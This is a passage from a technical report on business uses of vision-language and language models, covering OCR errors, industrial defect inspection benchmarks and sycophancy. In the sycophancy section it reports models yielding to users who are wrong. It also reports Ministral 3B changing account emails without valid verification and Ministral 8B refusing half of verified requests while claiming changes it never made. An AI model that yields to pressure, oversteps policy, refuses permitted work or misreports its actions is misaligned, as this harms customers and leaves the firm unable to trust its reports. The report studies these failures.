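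When He and colleagues trained their model with rewards only for clear characters, it scored 44.15 on unclear ones. Adding rewards for handling unclear characters properly and for the final answer raised that score to 61.34 and barely changed the model's results on ordinary documents. A model can evidently learn to leave a blank if it is rewarded for doing so.

Training data matter in the same way. Li and colleagues report that an error during the development of olmOCR 2, a VLM for documents, kept blank pages out of its training set. As a result, the model invented text when given a blank page. The fault did not show in its benchmark scores, which stayed the same after the developers fixed it. *UNIKIE-BENCH* describes similar behaviour on documents with a field blacked out for privacy, where some models confidently supply a value for the hidden text.

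### Overriding clear text

*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gives a simple example of the other fault. In a printed sentence with odd but legible words, the model DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast".

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured this systematically in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*. Their benchmark, FaithC4, has 1,455 single pages of web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5 per cent of the characters on each page and printed the result in clear type, so that every character was legible. On separate copies of each page, they shuffled the characters inside words ("standard" becomes "sdanartd"), swapped in similar-looking characters ("stsndord"), or replaced whole words with random letters ("xkpmewqi"). They left out shuffling for Chinese, which has no spaces between words.

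They tested 15 systems: eight general VLMs, five VLMs specialised in documents, and two traditional systems, Tesseract and docTR. The main measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words on the page. A system that replaces three words, drops two and adds one on a 600-word page has a word error rate of 1 per cent. For Chinese, the formula uses characters instead of words. The table lists English results for seven of the systems. A "rewrite" is an error that restores the original word.

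| System | Type | WER on unaltered pages (%) | Largest rise on altered pages (points) | Rewrites as a share of errors on scrambled words (%) | Error rate on untouched words, before and after scrambling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.35 → 0.41 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Document VLM | 0.16 | 0.84 | 16.16 | 0.37 → 0.93 |
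| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 0.22 | 2.29 | 27.35 | 0.35 → 2.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 0.30 | 3.31 | 31.33 | 0.40 → 2.93 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Document VLM | 0.25 | 3.42 | 58.63 | 0.42 → 3.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 1.38 | 6.90 | 46.37 | 1.34 → 7.89 |

The traditional systems lost at most 0.72 points, while the general VLMs lost up to 6.90. Tests on clean text would not have predicted this difference, since Qwen3.5-4B makes fewer errors than Tesseract on unaltered pages.

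The 58.63 per cent rewriting figure for olmOCR-2-7B is a share of its errors. The model misread only 4.81 per cent of the scrambled words, so it restored the original in roughly 3 out of every 100. These errors are hard to notice, though, because a restored word looks like a correct reading.

The models also made more errors on words that nobody had altered. Among general VLMs, Qwen3-VL-4B had the largest increase, with its error rate on these words rising by 7.3 times. The figures for olmOCR-2-7B imply a ninefold rise. A few misprints in an invoice's item descriptions could therefore make errors elsewhere on the page more likely.

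Lee and colleagues studied how rewriting happens by highlighting one word per page and asking Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original in 4.9 per cent of cases after shuffling, in 6.0 per cent after a swap of similar characters, and never after random replacement, which leaves no familiar word to recover. It restored up to 10 per cent of shuffled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. It directed more attention to the altered word than to the original at several stages of processing, so it was not overlooking the change. Almost all the rewrites happened when the altered word produced nearly the same internal representation as the original.

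Gemini-3-Flash is the exception among the general VLMs. It lost at most 0.23 points in English and never restored a scrambled word, so a strong language model can evidently copy text without rewriting it. Lee and colleagues do not establish what makes it different, so other developers have no method to follow. It also lost up to 2.11 points in Korean. Returning to older software would not solve that problem, because Tesseract had a word error rate of 40.10 per cent on unaltered Korean pages.

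Telling Qwen3-VL-4B not to correct anything cut the rise in errors on shuffled text from 2.04 points to 1.07, but errors on clean pages rose from 0.29 to 0.66 per cent.

Lee and colleagues at Amazon also tested systems on 150 real documents containing the company's ten-character product codes. Systems that first transcribed the page and passed the text to a language model had a median F1 of 93.5 per cent, against 68.6 per cent for VLMs that read the page directly. The comparison is uneven because the two-step systems all used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the codes, while the direct ones were small open models. One of these, Qwen3.5-4B, still reached 93.79 per cent.

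### Sums that come out right

When a model transcribes an invoice, changing a number matters more than correcting a spelling. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from real handwriting and asked VLMs to transcribe them. They counted how often a model made a "repair", meaning that it wrote the correct answer (333 in this example) instead of the one on the page.

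Any reader sometimes confuses digits, and some of these errors produce a true equation by chance. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama therefore measured each model's usual confusions on images where a meaningless triangle replaced the operator, and calculated how many repairs these would cause. In their main test, ten open models made 431 repairs in total, compared with about 42 expected from ordinary confusions. GPT-6 Luna made 31 against an expected 4, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 against 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10 against 2.9, too few to tell whether it has the fault.

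Of the 431 repairs, 218 changed digits that the same model had read correctly every time when it saw them without the operator and equals sign. This suggests that the models were not only guessing at unclear handwriting. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama asked for a single digit and then the whole equation in one reply, some models gave the digit as written and then changed it in the equation in up to 13.7 per cent of replies. The open models corrected at most 0.7 per cent of the same false equations when given them as typed text.

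Telling the models to copy errors exactly as written reduced repairs in all ten open models, but six still made them at well above the expected rate. Cutting up the image and showing one symbol at a time reduced repairs more. However, it also removed the context that helps resolve real ambiguities, and accuracy on correct equations fell by 24 to 85 percentage points.

These were mostly clean images of single equations, and the open models repaired false equations in only 0.9 to 8.0 per cent of readings. The effect was weaker on images degraded to look like scans. However, on photographs of handwritten solutions in which researchers had planted one wrong number, the models wrote the right number in 7 to 32 per cent of readings. If a supplier's invoice adds up wrongly, such a repair would let it pass the VAT check that should have stopped it.

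### Low average error and invented names

Errors of both kinds turned up in tests on an archive from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 pages of the archive, mostly typewritten and scanned from microfilm. CER, the character error rate, applies the word error formula to characters. Because the archive's contents are sensitive, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers.

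Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate, 1.72 per cent, but its mean was 11.17 per cent because it failed badly on some pages. The traditional system docTR had a higher median, 5.74 per cent, but a slightly lower mean, 10.23 per cent. A firm that chose by the median would get better readings of most pages but might not notice the bad failures on others.

Even a low error rate on a single page can hide a serious error, because the measure weights every character equally. Replacing the surname Pérez with Gómez makes the record name a different person, but it changes only three characters. On a page of 3,000 characters, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, the same as three misread commas.

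Gardella and colleagues found substitutions of this sort in several VLMs, which replaced people and countries with others, mostly where the page was clearly legible. In lists of names, some models added people who were not there. Where the microfilm was unreadable, most of the VLMs they compared wrote plausible words instead of the marker for illegible text that the prompt specified. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from their language priors and not from the image.

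Some VLMs corrected the archive's spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but not "permamentes". *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats whether a text reader should correct spelling as an open question. The answer surely depends on the use. Corrected spelling may make an archive easier to search, but correcting a product code or a surname introduces an error.

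Gardella and colleagues give examples of these faults but do not count them, so we cannot tell from their study how often a VLM invents a name. Microfilm is also harder to read than most business documents. But substitutions occurred on legible pages too, so a clean scan is not enough to prevent them.

### Missing text in long documents

VLMs also omit text. Gardella and colleagues found transcriptions that lacked the beginning, the end or a passage in the middle of a page. In other cases the model started well and then kept repeating the same fragment, often after a long row of dots like those that link an item to its price. Large omissions raise the character error rate, but calculating that rate requires a correct transcription.

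The risk grows with length because each token depends on those before it, so errors can build up. In a long document, the model must also continue tables across page breaks and keep track of which heading each paragraph belongs to. According to Li and colleagues, most benchmarks and training sets consist of single pages, and models tested on longer documents have trouble joining content across pages. A good score on one-page invoices is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle a forty-page contract well.

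Reading a page region by region keeps each piece of output short and can confine some errors to one region. But if the layout detector misses a region, such as a paragraph, the VLM never receives it, and later steps cannot restore it.

Published error rates may leave out the worst failures. Lee and colleagues excluded pages on which a system refused, produced almost nothing or got stuck repeating text. No system failed in these ways on more than 2.4 per cent of the English pages, but Gemma4-E2B did on 29.6 per cent of the Chinese pages. Software can easily detect such failures, but a missing clause in a transcription that reads smoothly is much harder to catch.

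## Multimodal quality control on the production line

An inspection system also starts from an image, but a screw or circuit board has no text to check the output against. The system has to decide whether the part is good, often while the line is moving. Unlike older detectors, which compare a score with a threshold, a VLM can name and describe a fault. However, in tests on the same images, VLMs were usually worse than the older detectors at telling good parts from faulty ones.

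### How PatchCore detects a fault

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a detector that needs only pictures of good parts. A neural network already trained on everyday photographs converts each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, or features, describing the patch and its immediate surroundings. PatchCore stores these features in a memory bank, which can get large. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), each picture has 784 patches, so 200 to 300 pictures of one product yield some 200,000 entries. PatchCore therefore thins the bank so that every discarded entry has a close neighbour among those it keeps.

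When a new part arrives, the software converts its picture in the same way and finds the stored entry closest to each patch. In its basic form, the anomaly score is the largest of these distances:

score = max over patches p of (min over stored entries m of ‖p − m‖)

PatchCore bases the score on the largest patch distance because a scratch may affect only one patch, and an average over the whole picture would hide it. It also adjusts the score according to how unusual the nearest stored entry is. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the part. The distances for all the patches also form a map that shows where the part looks unfamiliar.

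Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on 1,725 pictures from MVTec AD, a public collection covering 15 products and materials. It misclassified 42 of them with a quarter of its memory bank and 49 with 1 per cent. Each picture took 0.17 seconds with the smallest bank and 0.6 seconds with the full one. The error counts are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold that gave the best result on the test pictures, whereas a factory has to set its threshold before it knows which new parts are faulty.

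PatchCore cannot classify the faults it detects, and some faults are hard for it to detect at all. It compares each patch with the whole bank, regardless of where on the part the stored entries came from. If a tray is missing one of its two screws, the bare patch may closely match bare tray elsewhere. Engineers call this a logical fault because each piece looks normal but the arrangement is wrong.

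### What a VLM does with the same part

A typical VLM inspection uses two pictures and a written instruction. *MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave each model a reference picture of a good part, then the picture to inspect, and told it to look for differences that were defects. The model had to write out its reasoning and then answer yes or no. If yes, it also had to give the coordinates of a rectangle (a bounding box) around each fault and a label such as "broken".

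The label can help staff find the cause, since a scratch and a missing screw probably come from different machines. *M3-AD* (2026) reports that current VLMs do fairly well on simple surface faults but much worse on missing components and faulty arrangements, even though a model that recognises the components should also be able to notice when one is missing.

Staff can also change the inspection criteria in words. Yao and colleagues tried this with Anomaly-R1, a model they had trained for inspection. They gave it a list of the faults that can occur in each product and told it to ignore other minor differences. Its accuracy on VisA, another public collection, rose from 74.9 to 79.0 per cent. On a collection of metal parts, the share of defective parts it caught rose from 74.2 to 93.4 per cent, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 77.6 to 71.0 per cent. The instruction to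 ignore minor differences had, if anything, led to more false alarms there. Raising PatchCore's threshold, by contrast, can only reduce the number of alarms.

When a model answers only yes or no, staff have no threshold to adjust. They also get no score for each pixel, though developers can add one. *GenAU* (2026) describes a VLM with two extra tokens whose internal states help it mark the defective and normal areas of a picture. These tokens let one model both outline and describe a fault, but its measured performance at detection and outlining fell somewhat.

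Small faults can also disappear when images are shrunk before the model processes them. According to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026), most VLMs shrink images to 224 or 336 pixels a side. When a 640-pixel image is reduced to 336 pixels, a three-pixel-wide scratch becomes less than two pixels wide. PatchCore's original tests also used 224-pixel images. The small size is a design choice, and some newer VLMs accept much larger images.

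### MMAD and what its average conceals

*MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad benchmark of VLMs as inspectors. It has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 pictures from four public collections, covering 38 kinds of product. GPT-4V, an early VLM, drafted the questions, and 26 people spent more than 200 hours checking them. Of the seven tasks, one is to decide whether the part has a defect, four concern the defect's type, location, appearance and likely effects, and two concern the product itself. The model normally also receives one picture of a good part.

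The best model in 2024 was GPT-4o, which averaged 74.9 per cent. Two more recent systems score above 80 per cent. *AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on more than 620,000 inspection examples. An ordinary VLM encodes each picture separately, so fine differences may be lost before the language model can compare them. AD-Copilot has an extra module that compares the two encoded pictures and passes the result to the language model as 100 additional tokens. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the other system, EVAD, which makes an existing model examine parts of the picture more closely before it answers.

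The table shows accuracy on four of the seven tasks, along with the average for all seven.

| | Is there a defect? (%) | What type? (%) | Where is it? (%) | What product is it? (%) | Average of seven tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| Other people | 86.9 | 66.3 | 85.6 | 89.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.6 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 95.0 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 95.2 | 75.8 |
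| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 94.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with EVAD | 78.9 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 96.5 | 81.4 |
| AD-Copilot | 74.0 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 82.3 |

AD-Copilot has the highest average of the systems in the table and beats the non-experts. But on the first question, defect detection, which matters most on a production line, it scores 74.0 per cent, against 95.2 per cent for experts and 50 per cent for guessing. Its training raised the average by about ten points over the original Qwen model, but raised defect detection by less than three. Factories also gain little from a model that can identify the product, because they already know what they are making.

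The human scores are rough estimates. Eight people answered 177 questions between them, and the three experts were researchers in defect detection, not working inspectors. AD-Copilot's lead of less than two points over the experts in describing defects could easily be due to chance, but its 21-point deficit in detecting them is much harder to explain by chance.

GPT-4o is now old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 also have successors. None of these studies tested the Gemini 4 or GPT-6 models, which may do better, but newer models are not always better at this task. GPT-5.5 detected defects only slightly more accurately than GPT-4o and much less accurately than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

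### A second look at the part

A person who is unsure about a part will usually look more closely. EVAD gives the model a way to do something similar without further training. The model first gives a verdict on the whole picture and proposes up to three places to inspect. A separate program finds those places, and the software then tries up to 16 more views, some closer and some wider. For each view, the model compares the part with the good reference and gives three ratings between 0 and 1: how clearly it can assess the spot (V), how strongly the view suggests a defect (A) and how strongly it suggests a normal part (N). The software combines them:

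evidence = V × (A − N)

A fairly clear view with ratings of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.64 in favour of a defect. The software discards views that score between −0.4 and 0.4, selects up to three of the rest, and prompts the model to reconsider its first verdict.

On the MVTec AD pictures in MMAD, the second look caught 38 defective parts that the model had first passed and withdrew 17 false alarms. It also introduced errors, rejecting 9 good parts and passing 5 defective parts that the model had first judged correctly. When the second look considered only evidence of defects, it withdrew 8 false alarms and wrongly passed 2 defective parts. Allowing evidence of normality therefore saved 9 more good parts but let 3 more defective ones through. That trade-off might be more acceptable for toothbrushes than for brake parts, where a missed defect is more dangerous.

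The results also vary by product. Accuracy in detecting defects rose from 60.3 to 74.1 per cent on supermarket goods, but fell from 82.4 to 80.8 per cent on VisA. On MVTec LOCO, which includes logical faults, it rose from 62.7 to 69.5 per cent, which is still low. A full search takes more than twenty model calls per question, which would be hard to fit into the time available on a fast line.

Giving a model more time to reason in words may not help. When Jiang and colleagues compared models for AD-Copilot, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B detected defects with 56.3 per cent accuracy, while the ordinary version reached 68.7 per cent. More text cannot recover a detail that the model missed in the picture. *M3-AD* describes a system that instead teaches the model when to revise its verdict. In training, the model gains a point for correcting a wrong verdict, loses a point for making a right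 one wrong, and loses half a point for reconsidering without changing the outcome. With this and some preparatory training, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL improved from 72.6 to 80.3 per cent.

*M3-AD* also shows that accuracy varies widely by product. GPT-5.1 Mini was right on 83.9 per cent of surface textures such as fabric, but on only 53.6 per cent of workpieces and 59.6 per cent of electronic components. A good result on leather or tiles is therefore a poor guide to performance on circuit boards.

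### Blur, poor light and open questions

Benchmark pictures are usually sharp and well lit, while parts on a conveyor may be moving or in shadow. In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how these conditions affect VLMs. They focused on models with about four billion parameters, which a factory could run on its own equipment without sending pictures to an outside supplier. They took 410 pictures of 20 kinds of object and used software to blur half and darken the rest. The models answered the same 4,510 multiple-choice and 7,380 open questions about the original and the degraded pictures.

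Overall accuracy fell only slightly. The best of the small models, Qwen3-VL-4B, fell from 88.3 to 86.1 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model included for comparison, fell from 93.8 to 93.0. Accuracy fell more on questions about defects. GPT-5 Nano lost 2.6 points overall but 6.6 points when it had to compare a part with a defect-free reference. Blur can hide a fine crack in a bottle, though the bottle itself usually remains recognisable.

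The effect of a reference picture depended on the model. It raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on defects in the original pictures from 76.6 to 84.9 per cent, but lowered InternVL2-4B's from 57.6 to 46.1 per cent. A manufacturer would need to test its chosen model with and without a reference.

Multiple-choice questions make the task easier than it would be in a factory, because the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options. On open questions, only 72.8 per cent of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers scored at least 3 out of 5. Part of the difference comes from stricter marking, because a high score required an answer to be complete and useful as well as correct. GPT-5 marked the answers and agreed with human judges in 93.8 per cent of the cases they checked.

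The answers scored higher for style and relevance than for technical accuracy and completeness. One model described an oil stain on a ceramic tile as a small sea creature. Others gave a voltage rating for a medicine capsule and the diameter of a bottle cap that wasn't there. These models also gave different verdicts when an inspector's question suggested the answer. Arunan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real inspection records or professional inspectors to draw on, so their questions may differ from those factory staff would ask.

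### From test accuracy to alarms on the line

Even a high accuracy score does not tell a manufacturer how many alarms will be real. That also depends on how many parts are defective. Suppose a line makes 1,000 parts, of which 10 are defective. An inspection system catches 95 per cent of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. On average, it will raise 9.5 real alarms and 49.5 false ones:

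real share of alarms = 9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16 per cent

The system is right about 95 per cent of the parts, but only about one alarm in six is real. If half the parts were defective, 95 per cent of its alarms would be real. At the original defect rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent for half the alarms to be real.

Test collections contain far more defective parts than a normal production line does. In MMAD, 61 per cent of the pictures show a defect. The share of alarms that are correct will therefore be much higher in such a test than in the factory. MMAD averages the accuracy on good parts and the accuracy on defective parts, which keeps the high proportion of defects from distorting the score. But a model that misses many defects can get the same average as one that rejects many good parts.

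*MMR-AD*, by Yao and colleagues, separates these errors better. It tested VLMs and older detectors on pictures from the same collections. On VisA, GPT-5 caught 94.5 per cent of the defective parts and PatchCore, an older detector, caught 80.3 per cent. But only 63.3 per cent of GPT-5's alarms were correct, against 90.7 per cent for PatchCore. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that GPT-5 rejected roughly 70 per cent of the good parts and PatchCore about 12 per cent. These estimates are approximate because the published scores are averages over several products.

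At that rate, GPT-5 would raise about 700 false alarms on the line with 10 defective parts in 1,000, and only about one alarm in 75 would be real. PatchCore would raise about 120 false alarms, with about one alarm in 16 being real, and would miss two defective parts. Neither result would satisfy many manufacturers, but they could adjust PatchCore's threshold to reduce false alarms in exchange for missing more defects.

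This comparison favours PatchCore, which had learned from many good examples of the same products, while GPT-5 received a single reference picture for each part. The test also used the threshold that suited PatchCore best. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the prompt may have contributed to its many false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected about three-quarters of the good parts in this test, yet it reached 83.1 per cent on MMAD's question about whether there was a defect. MMAD includes other products, but its question is also simpler and doesn't require the model to look for faults to outline. A manufacturer should therefore measure both error rates with the prompt it plans to use.

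### A correct verdict with the wrong explanation

A VLM can correctly reject a part and still point to the wrong place. Researchers check for this by comparing the model's bounding box with the true one. They usually measure intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Scores range from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box that contains the whole defect but has ten times its area scores 0.1.

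Yao and colleagues counted a box as correct if it scored at least 0.1. Even with this low threshold, GPT-5 found only 31.0 per cent of the faulty areas on VisA, although it classified 94.5 per cent of the defective parts as faulty. Many of its correct verdicts must therefore have come with a misplaced box or with some of the faults missing. PatchCore found 51.2 per cent of the faulty areas when the researchers turned its map into boxes.

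Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added bounding boxes to MMAD. AD-Copilot's boxes had an average IoU of 0.25 and reached 0.5 in 21 per cent of cases. Seed1.5-VL, the best general model they tested, averaged 0.17. AD-Copilot scored 76.4 per cent on MMAD's multiple-choice question about location, but that score is a poor guide to whether it can mark a defect for a repair worker, because choosing "top left" from four options is much easier than drawing a box around a scratch.

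Training can reward this error, because a model that gets full marks for saying "yes" to a defective part gets them even when it has mistaken a harmless reflection for the defect. Yao and colleagues noticed this while training Anomaly-R1 and began to deduct 0.2 points for every real defect that the model's boxes missed. Rewarding accurate boxes seems to improve the verdict as well. When Jiang and colleagues trained AD-Copilot without that reward, its accuracy in detecting defects fell from 74.0 to 65.9 per cent.

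The written report can contain further errors. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* describes fluent reports with incorrect maintenance codes, the wrong level of urgency and references to procedures that don't exist. A lookup can reject a nonexistent procedure, but it can't catch valid-but-wrong errors, such as a real code for the wrong repair or a box drawn around an undamaged area. A worker who follows the report may inspect that area, find nothing wrong and return a defective part to the line.

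### Three ways to use a VLM

The simplest arrangement is to let the VLM decide alone. This may suit a small workshop that makes many different products and has too few pictures of each to train a detector, but false alarms are a serious drawback at larger volumes. *Beyond Human Performance* (2026) tested several VLMs in pharmaceutical quality control, where they sorted 451 pictures of Petri dishes into valid and invalid before other software counted the bacterial colonies. GPT-4o had a false-negative rate of 5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 30 per cent. The paper interprets the false positives as valid dishes that the model rejected, but it also treats the low false-negative rate as a sign that the model rarely misses valid dishes. These readings contradict each other, and the difference matters because rejecting a valid dish wastes time, while accepting an invalid one could spoil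 the count.

In the second arrangement, a detector such as PatchCore inspects every part and the VLM describes only the parts the detector rejects. The manufacturer keeps the detector's score and threshold, and in the earlier example the VLM would process only 59 of every 1,000 parts. However, about 50 of those 59 would be good, and a prompt that tells the VLM to describe the defect would make it more likely to invent one.

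Showing the detector's findings to the VLM can also make it less accurate. When they built MMAD, Jiang and colleagues marked the areas that PatchCore flagged as suspicious and gave the marked pictures to InternVL2-40B. Its accuracy in detecting defects fell by 3.9 to 12.6 points, depending on the marking style. Boxes around the true defects raised it by 10.1 points, so the model could use accurate marks. Accuracy fell with PatchCore's marks because its map also highlights areas on good parts, and the VLM treated the marks as evidence of a defect. A safer design would send the VLM only the parts that score above the threshold and keep its description separate from the decision to reject.

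A manufacturer could instead let the VLM cancel the detector's alarms. Suppose it clears 80 per cent of the false alarms but also 10 per cent of the real ones. The 59 alarms would fall to about 18, of which nearly half would be real, and one more defective part per 1,000 would reach customers. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off for circuit boards, using a conventional model as the second stage. Operators find that many of the boards the inspection machine rejects are good. The second model saves them work by clearing some of these boards, but any defective board it clears is a "slip", in industry terms.

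The third arrangement reserves the VLM for difficult cases. *Cost-Aware Vision--Language Model Arbitration for Fabric Structure Recognition A Deployable Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a small model that identifies types of fabric in about 18 milliseconds per picture on a camera module. The system sends the ambiguous pictures, 28 per cent of the total, to a VLM in the cloud. The combination was right on 94.5 per cent of pictures from the four hardest classes, compared with 73.3 per cent for the VLM alone and 66.7 per cent for a small model alone. The last two figures come from a different sample, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The system was also tested on recognising fabric structures, not on finding defects.

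This arrangement avoids most of the delay and cost of model calls, but the VLM can't correct errors that the small model makes with high confidence, because those cases are never sent to it. The cloud model's result also arrives later, so a moving line would need somewhere to hold the doubtful parts until then.

There is much less evidence from working factories than from public image datasets, and some of the measured gains involve no language model. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a system by Maślanka and colleagues that connects a smart camera to a production-line controller. The controller checks three consecutive inspection results before it acts, which cut false positives by 28 per cent compared with the camera alone. A manufacturer with too many false alarms could try a similar check before adding a vision-language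 model.

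## Sycophancy: when the model yields to a customer, colleague or supplier

An inspector can change a vision-language model's verdict by asking a leading question, without adding any evidence. A customer who insists on a refund, a manager who dislikes a figure, or a supplier whose paperwork describes the goods as perfect can have the same effect. This happens partly because of how developers train the models.

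After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on human preferences. Raters choose which of two replies to the same message they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people favour replies that agree with them, so agreement can earn a reward even when the person is wrong.

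A slight preference is enough to have a large effect. Suppose that when a user is wrong, raters choose the reply that agrees over the reply that corrects in 55 per cent of comparisons. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, the difference between the two rewards is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by

e^(0.20/β)

where β sets how strongly the developer penalises departures from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88 per cent of the time. Developers also reward accuracy, which pulls the other way, but the balance can slip, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

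A fixed-script chatbot was not sycophantic, because it had not been trained to please. Its refund script checked the order history however hard the customer pushed. But if the order history was wrong, no explanation from the customer could change the outcome. A firm that installs a language model wants it to accept valid corrections like that one without yielding to pressure alone.

Strictly speaking, sycophancy means yielding to the user. A model can also trust a biased statement in the records, such as a sales representative's note that a price fits the customer's budget or a supplier's certification of its own parts. Nobody is arguing with the model in these cases, and the employee asking the question may only want an accurate answer. But trusting an interested party can lead to the same bad refund or purchase as yielding to the user.

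### Resisting more and judging better

Tests of sycophancy often count how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, and so would the old script. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, avoid this problem with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions. Let H be the rate at which a model concedes when the user is right, and F the rate at which it concedes when the user is wrong. Then:

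d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', measures how much more readily the model concedes to users who are right than to users who are wrong. Bias, c, measures its general reluctance to concede, and is negative when the model concedes easily.

Suppose one support agent concedes to 90 per cent of the customers who are right and 50 per cent of those who are wrong. Its d' is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and its c is −0.64. A stricter agent concedes to 60 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. Its d' is 0.25 − (−1.04) = 1.29, and its c is 0.39. The stricter agent gives in to far fewer wrong customers because it concedes less often to everyone, but it is no better at telling which customers are wrong.

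The better agent for a firm depends on how many of its customers' complaints are justified and on the cost of each type of error. If 50 of 100 complaints are justified, the lenient agent makes 30 wrong decisions on average and the stricter one makes 27.5. If 90 are justified, the lenient agent makes 14 and the stricter one makes 37.5, nearly all of them refusals of justified complaints.

### Abandoned answers and protected accounts

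In a study published in October 2026, Basta and colleagues asked seven models questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and for each model kept the questions it answered the same way every time. A simulated user then argued for the correct answer if the model had been wrong and for an incorrect one if it had been right, using the same wording in both cases.

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded to a user who was wrong in at most 25 per cent of conversations under any type of pressure. Three Ministral models conceded in 53 to 81 per cent, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55 to 97 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B in 96 to 100 per cent. These five weaker models also accepted at least 79 per cent of valid corrections, so they would score well on a test that measured only that. The GPT-6 models had a d', a measure of how well a model distinguishes valid corrections from wrong ones, between 1.5 and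 1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9. Llama conceded too often for a reliable estimate of d'.

When the user cited a textbook, five of the seven models were more likely to concede than when the user simply disagreed, and DeepSeek and the Ministral models became worse at judging whether the user was right. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real titles could use that as a clue. More forceful wording did little to increase concessions, and it made the GPT-6 models concede less.

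Basta and colleagues then gave the same models a customer-support job. A customer asked to change the email address on an account, and the policy allowed this only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. In 960 conversations each, five models, including Llama, never changed the address or claimed to have changed it without valid verification. They also carried out at least 98 per cent of verified requests. A model's willingness to abandon a correct answer therefore did not predict whether it would break this policy.

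The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B changed accounts without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the customer claimed some authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the policy, but it refused half of the verified requests, and in another fifth it reported the change as done without having called the tool.

Llama's results probably differed because defending an answer about law meant working through a hard question again, while defending the account only meant reading one line in its prompt. Firms should not rely on that line alone, since ordinary transaction validation can block an email change when the identity check has failed, whatever the model requests.

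Prompting did little to improve the models' judgement. When Basta and colleagues told Llama to change an answer only if the evidence survived a second check, its rate of conceding to wrong users who claimed authority fell from 97 to 11 per cent, but its rate of conceding to users who were right also fell, from 99 to 38 per cent. The same instruction made GPT-6 Luna less likely to concede to anyone, without improving its ability to distinguish right users from wrong ones (d'). A firm that tested only with customers who made false claims would count both changes as successes.

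### Pressure on an auditor's assistant

Many business decisions are estimates rather than yes-or-no checks, such as whether an account is verified. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested whether people could push an AI assistant away from an estimate that the evidence supports. In one case, a manufacturer has set aside $850,000 for customer debts it does not expect to collect, while the auditors expect $1.95 million. Management explains the gap with two items of $550,000 each but has documents for only one, so the evidence supports $1.4 million.

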